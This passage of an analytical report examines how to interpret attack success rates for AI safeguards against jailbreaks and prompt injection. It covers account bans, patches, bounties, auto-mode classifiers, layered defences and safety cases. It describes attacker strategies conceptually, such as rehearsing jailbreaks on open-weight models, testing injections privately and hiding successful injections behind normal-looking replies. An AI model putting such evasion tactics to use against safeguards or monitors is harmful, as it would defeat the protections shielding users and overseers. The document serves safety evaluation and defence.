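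Bans make an attacker pay for replacement accounts, but the average number of attempts needed is still 100 when *p* is 1%. At $20 each, the six accounts in the second row cost about $120. If requiring proof of identity raised the price of a usable account to $500, the six would cost about $3,000. OpenAI lists both enforcement against individual users and "trust-based access" among its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5.

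The formula assumes that *p* and *d* stay the same, that attempts are independent and that the developer can't link one account to another. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than it predicts, and those who keep repeating a useless trick will do worse. In an extreme case, one attacker in 100 has a prompt that always works and the other 99 have none that works. The average *p* is 1%, but 20 accounts won't help the 99, and the attacker with the working prompt needs only one.

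Developers can also lower *p* after a suspicious failure. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher risk more strictly, and has trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose *p* drops from 1% to 0.1% after an account's first failure. With *d* still at 5%, the chance of success falls from 17% to about 3% with one account, and from 97% to about 44% with 20. A tester who makes 200 attempts from an account exempt from such measures won't see this effect.

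Many attackers practise without risking a ban, because they can develop an attack on an open-weight model on their own computer and bring only the finished version to the real target. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial ones. If practice raises *p* to 30% on the first real attempt and *d* is 5%, the attacker has a 90% chance of success on one account.

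An attacker who plants an injection in a web page doesn't need an account on the victim's system. When the injection fails, the developer can block the page but has no account to ban. The attacker may not learn that it failed, which makes the attack harder to improve. But an attacker who can subscribe to the same agent can first test the injection on a private page and see how the agent responds.

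### How realistic the strongest attackers are

Tests such as those by Nasr and colleagues assume a highly skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and hundreds of tries. One could object that hardly anyone like this is attacking a typical email assistant, so the resulting rates of 90% or more are a poor guide to its users' actual risk. Known incidents give the objection some support. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, updated its list of the ten biggest risks in language-model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten in a ranking based only on recorded incidents, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

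There is good evidence that most attackers don't need to be skilled, because they can reuse the work of those who are. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI says a person could find some of the techniques that worked with a 15-minute search. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak also relied on a public vulnerability. However, Timm and colleagues adapted most of what they found, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts. Copying prompts word for word may no longer be enough against better-defended models.

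Automation also reduces the skill attackers need. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The agents in the DeepMind tests described earlier wrote and revised prompt injections without human help. Both show directly that programs can do work that used to need an expert, but both came from well-funded research teams. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's responses because running them on every model and request would have been too expensive.

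Other kinds of hacking provide more dramatic but less direct evidence. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), models tried to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in five hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, whereas a criminal would first have to get past them or find an unprotected model that is nearly as good. Still, attackers may soon commonly have budgets that were unrealistic for them two years ago.

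It is also possible that the incident record understates what is happening. The number of recorded incidents is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share reported

We can't infer how many attacks were attempted or succeeded from the number of publicly recorded incidents alone. If attackers make 500 attempts, 2% succeed, and victims notice and report every success, the public record will contain ten incidents. It will also contain ten if attackers make 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, but only 5% of the 200 successes are recorded.

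OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check without knowing how many attempts the companies stopped. Poor detection is probably another reason. Entrants in the contest with 464 attackers hid thousands of successful injections behind normal-looking replies. This shows that attackers can hide a successful injection from the user, though not that real attackers often do. Some injections may also be recorded as other kinds of incident. If an injection makes an agent leak customer data, the victim may report a data leak and never learn the cause.

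Low rewards may also explain why incidents have been rare, since until recently few agents could do anything very profitable for a thief. AISI reports that people increasingly trust agents with tasks such as transferring assets, so if low rewards have been holding attackers back, incidents should become more common. If strong defences are the main reason, incidents could stay rare while the number of blocked attempts grows. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many attacks they block and how many successful ones they later find in their logs.

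The evidence that motivated attackers exist is clearer for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and of states using them for cyberattacks. These cases don't show how good the attackers were at defeating safeguards, because a weakly protected model may have answered without a jailbreak.

The objection is therefore right about some uses of a strongest-attacker test. A 95% success rate in such a test doesn't predict how many incidents will occur next week. But having few recorded incidents is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attack once attacking it became worth the effort.

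### Patches and bounties

Companies can respond to a reported attack quickly. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The 50% success rate was accurate for the version CAISI tested, which the fixes replaced.

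A success rate near zero on a patched attack is weak evidence about the next attack, as with a filter trained on a public attack set. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 possible attacks work on a system, and the developer learns of five and blocks them. Someone who tries attacks at random then succeeds 1.5% of the time, down from 2%, and needs about 67 tries on average, up from 50. If the developer instead fixes a weakness that 15 of the 20 attacks share, the success rate falls to 0.5% and the average rises to 200 tries. Retesting the five reported attacks would give a success rate of zero in both cases.

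An improvement can also be limited to one subject. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as before or more, so testing only biology would have overstated the improvement.

Similar caution applies to OpenAI's own figures. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every response other than a refusal counts as a success, the ASR fell from 41% to 8.5% before any outside filters. That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI knows about, but only attempts by new attackers can show how far it extends beyond them.

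AISI's repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 come closer to measuring this. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates after the six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final version. A useful report on a patch would give the time skilled attackers needed to find a new jailbreak before and after the change. An increase from six hours to 60 would show that the patch had done more than block one prompt.

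Bounty programmes pay outsiders to report new attacks, which keeps this kind of testing going after release. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had started, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A bounty also lets someone who has found a jailbreak sell it to the developer, who will block it, instead of to a criminal. But it can attract many more people to search for attacks, and some of them may publish what they find or sell it elsewhere.

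A company that isn't prepared to act on the reports may mishandle them, according to the two agencies' advice as summarised by Professional Security. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure arrangements. Those vendors may have few publicly recorded jailbreaks partly because researchers have nowhere to report them.

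When reports do arrive, the developer has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and an ASR alone is a poor guide. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. On this scale, a prompt that works 20% of the time on almost any dangerous request could rank above one that works every time but only produces rude jokes.

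All of this depends on the developer controlling the system. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can publish a safer version, but it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded. For those copies, the cost to first success can only fall, because every published attack will keep working.

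## Which deployment decisions the figures can support

Developers often use a threshold to turn an attack success rate into a release decision. Suppose the makers of the email assistant decide to release it if fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed. They measure a rate of 0.4% and go ahead. Their reasoning depends on at least five further premises, which they may never have written down:

- The tested attacks are like the ones real attackers will use.
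- The testers had as many attempts, and as much time and money, as real attackers will have.
- The judge counted the successes correctly.
- A successful attack does a limited and known amount of harm.
- The assistant, its safeguards and its attackers stay much the same after release.

If any of these is false, a rate of 0.4% doesn't show that the release is acceptable. The 1% limit needs a justification too, since a rate that is fine for an assistant that sorts newsletters may be far too high for one that pays invoices.

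### Evidence for the premises

The best evidence about which attacks matter comes from skilled outsiders who attack the finished product. Telling them more than a real attacker would know helps. Anthropic gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. It also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a bug bounty that finds no jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

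Testers need a description of the attacker to judge whether the attempt budget was realistic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. At one message a minute, that attacker could make about 20,000 attempts in two weeks. A test that allows 200 attempts per goal covers a little over three hours of this.

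The evidence for the judge is a human-labelled sample of this system's own responses. Clymer and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer was as helpful as the model's answer would have been without safeguards. An attack that gets only vague answers no longer counts as a full success.

The harm from a successful attack depends partly on what else the attacker could have used. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even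 though the attack success rate could be the same on both dates.

A developer has to retest after each change to show that an attack success rate still holds, and changes are frequent. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it would block fewer harmless requests. Its February 2026 risk report describes repeated changes to the classifiers on its most capable models, generally with a dedicated bug bounty before each significant change.

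### Checking a new version

A regression test needs very few of the five premises, because it only compares two versions on the same attacks. The attacks don't have to resemble real ones, and the judge's errors matter only if they differ between versions. For example, Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. Any difference is a fault worth investigating, even if no attacker would send those prompts.

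The test needs to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeeded on the old version and 30 of 1,000 succeed on the new one. If both versions were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3%, the developer would need about 3,800 attempts on each version.

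A total can also hide new failures. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research retested it on attacks that the company had never seen. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. The totals show only an improvement, so a developer would find the new misses only by comparing the results attack by attack.

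### Choosing between two safeguards

A developer choosing between two safeguards needs to know which does better on cases that are fair to both. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with the safeguard it would replace, a person approving each risky command.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of times the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

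| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the two safeguards were equally good, their 806 disagreements should have split roughly evenly. They split 800 to 6, which is very unlikely to be chance. The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

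These results strongly support comparing auto mode with the testers on that set of commands. The testers worked in a test environment, and programmers protecting their own company's database might be more careful. But those programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The published results omit how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

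Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

These figures don't measure how well auto mode handles a targeted attack. The commands in the study looked dangerous, and nobody had chosen them because auto mode would miss them, as an attacker would. An attacker who finds a command that auto mode always allows faces a block rate of zero, whatever the rate is for other commands. In Rehberger's attack, described earlier, each step looked reasonable, and the attack worked in most runs. People clicking through prompts might have missed it as often or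 more often, so auto mode could still be the better choice against attackers, but we can't tell from this study because it included no such attack.

### Accepting a limited loss

Sometimes a developer or a customer knows that some attacks will succeed and wants to know whether the losses are tolerable. This needs an estimate of how many attacks will arrive and what each success costs:

expected loss = pages read × share that are hostile × ASR × loss per success

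Suppose an agent reads ten million web pages a day for all its users, and one page in 100,000 is hostile. It then reads 100 hostile pages a day. If each has a 0.2% chance of hijacking the agent, about 73 attacks will succeed each year. If the chance is 60%, nearly 22,000 will. With a spending limit that caps each loss at $50, the yearly cost would be at most about $3,650 at the lower rate and $1.1 million at the higher one.

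Both rates come from tests of Claude Opus 5. The 0.2% is its rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) cites that result as a sign of progress. The 60% is the lower end of Rehberger's results. Gray Swan's 2.0% rate for 15 attempts would be wrong here because the formula already counts every hostile page as a separate attempt.

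The result is a product, so an error in any input changes it by the same factor. What matters is how wrong each input could be:

| Share of pages that are hostile | ASR | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 730 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% | 2,190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 21,900 |

The company can count the pages its agent reads, but it has to guess what share of them are hostile. If that guess is ten times too low, so is the estimate of successful attacks. Replacing the weaker attacks with the stronger one multiplies the estimate by 300. The attack success rate therefore affects the estimate most in this example, even though it is the only input that anyone has measured in a formal test.

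Real attackers would use a mixture of strong and weak attacks. If only one hostile page in 300 carried the 60% attack and the rest carried attacks that work 0.2% of the time, the rare attack would cause half of the successes and double the total to about 146 a year. So the most important number is the share of attackers who have the strong attack. No benchmark measures that share, and it can rise suddenly if somebody publishes the method.

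Even if successful attacks average 73 a year, they may come in clusters rather than one every five days. A popular page with a working injection could produce all 73 in an afternoon. A company that can tolerate 73 successful attacks spread over a year should check that it can also tolerate 73 in one day.

### Relying on a safeguard as a security boundary

A security boundary is a barrier that the rest of a system is designed to rely on. A company that treats auto mode as a boundary might give its coding agent the password to a production database, assuming that an attacker's command will never run. Tests can only disprove that assumption, so the company needs the kind of guarantee by design described earlier.

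Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of vendors who claim their filters catch "95% of attacks", because in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". A 99% block rate also fails, because attackers will find the one malicious input in 100 that gets through and send it repeatedly. A website owner who learned that such an input could reach the database would treat this as a bug to fix.

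Defenders of imperfect safeguards reply that developers use several together. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Anthropic took this approach, known as defence in depth, with Fable 5. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not currently possible for any developer. It tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and shut down any that worked. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

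Errors are rarely independent, though, and the study of 1,053 testers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Auto mode missed 116 commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught six. Using both safeguards would have raised the block rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Attackers make the overlap worse because they look for inputs that get past every layer.

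A developer may also list a layer of defense that adds little protection. In May 2025, Anthropic's plan for protecting its most capable models included offline classifiers, which look for jailbreaks after they happen. By its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had given them less priority because it hadn't found their results useful enough to act on.

Layers of defense help most when they do different jobs. A filter reduces the number of successful attacks, a spending limit caps the money lost to each one, and monitoring reduces how long an attack keeps working. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is well worth having on a shopping agent with a $50 spending limit. If the agent holds the database password, the company still depends on nobody finding an attack in the other 1%, because a single one could expose the database.

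Despite the testers' poor results, human review can be one of these layers if people save it for high-stakes changes, as Anthropic advises. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, someone who sees three important requests a day is likely to read them more carefully than someone who sees 100 routine ones.

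### Where one success would be catastrophic

For harms such as a biological attack, the tolerable number of successes is close to zero, and nobody can check an estimate by waiting a year and counting incidents. Some developers therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't help a malicious user much even without safeguards, so the ASR hardly matters. In a control case, the model could help, and the argument depends on the safeguards.

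Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, set out an example of a control case. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely route to the harm. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer plots how many requests each has got answered against the hours spent. Instead of banning accounts, which would interrupt the search, the developer adds time to a red-teamer's total for each ban they would have received. The added time is based on a separate team's estimate of how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

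To convert these hours into risk, Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of people who attempt the harm each year by the expected damage from a success, and by the average chance of success given how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower that chance by adding delay. If someone would reach a given chance of success after *t* weeks with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes *E* weeks, they now reach it after *t* + *E* weeks, by which time many people will have given up.

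In an invented example, ten people attempt the harm each year. Five give up after 10 weeks and the other five after 30. Getting past the safeguards takes 20 weeks.

| | Chance of success in 10 weeks | Chance of success in 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Unprotected model | 0.2% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Protected model | 0% | 0.2% | 0.01 |

People who persist for 30 weeks get only ten useful weeks with the protected model, so they have a 0.2% chance of success, the same as if they had used an unprotected model for ten weeks. Releasing the unprotected model adds 0.055 successes a year, or one every 18 years, while releasing the protected model adds 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

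An AISI expert needed roughly seven hours to get past the safeguards on the better defended of the two models described in the previous section. If the safeguards delayed attackers by only seven hours, the protected model would be nearly as dangerous as the unprotected one. The delay would be much longer if novices were far slower than the expert, as AISI expects, or if the developer kept blocking jailbreaks so that attackers had to keep finding new ones.

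The safety case also depends on how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause harm in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

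Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses similar reasoning about biological weapons. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that are public and keep working. It had predicted these would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it knew of none since May 2025. It was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month were looking for them. It acknowledged that fixing the ones they found had taken longer than it hoped. It judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this area was "very low but not negligible".

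Six months later, Anthropic revised that judgment for a reason unrelated to jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

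Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and said other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

The classifiers blocked none of those contractors' requests, however well the same classifiers resisted the bounty hunters. Evidence about a safeguard's strength has to come with evidence that the safeguard is running everywhere the model is. Mowshowitz responded that if people say they got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided them entirely and never needed a jailbreak.

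### Official guidance and a suspended model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or assess it. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute presented Clymer and colleagues' work as a way to connect such evidence to decisions.

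Developers have to derive an ASR threshold from their own requirements, because the five steps don't include a standard one. The wording of those requirements is important. One of the institute's example requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Any ASR above zero would violate that requirement if it were taken literally. The institute therefore advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

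The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that an unstated requirement can have serious consequences. Before launch, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. After learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, described earlier, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

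Anthropic objected that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if it were applied to every developer. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound, since every model in the tests described here has failed against some attack. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it's unclear whether officials were applying a zero-success standard or were worried about something else.

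The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the original bypass was evidence of one gap rather than of generally weak safeguards.

### What a report has to state

For a reader to use an attack success rate in any of these decisions, the report has to state:

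- whether the rate counts attempts, goals or scenarios, and what made one a success
- which version of the system the testers attacked, when, through which product and with which safeguards running
- where the attacks came from, whether anyone adapted them to this system and whether the developer had trained on them
- what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had at each goal and whether failures led to bans
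- who or what judged the attempts, and how often that judge is wrong about this system's responses
- the raw counts, including how many scenarios and how many kinds of technique succeeded
- the highest rate for any attack and any setting, as well as the average
- how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked
- what a successful attacker gains, and what limits the harm
- what has changed since the test, and what would make the developer repeat it

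This doesn't have to take up much space. The makers of the email assistant could replace their bare 0.4% with a paragraph like this one:

In May, four outside testers who had read our design documents attacked version 3.2 with its input filter on. We had not trained on their attacks. They had 100 attempts at each of 80 goals, with no bans, and changed their attacks as they went. A program checked where every file went. The assistant sent a dummy file to the wrong address in 31 of the 8,000 attempts. Those 31 attempts covered six goals and all used the same technique. When the testers sent their best email another 50 times, it worked 20 times. The filter blocked 60 of 5,000 ordinary emails. A successful attacker gets one attachment per email. We replaced the filter in June and have not repeated the test.

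Attacks succeeded on 0.4% of attempts, persistent attackers reached 7.5% of the goals, and the best email worked 40% of the time. All three figures are for a filter the company no longer uses.
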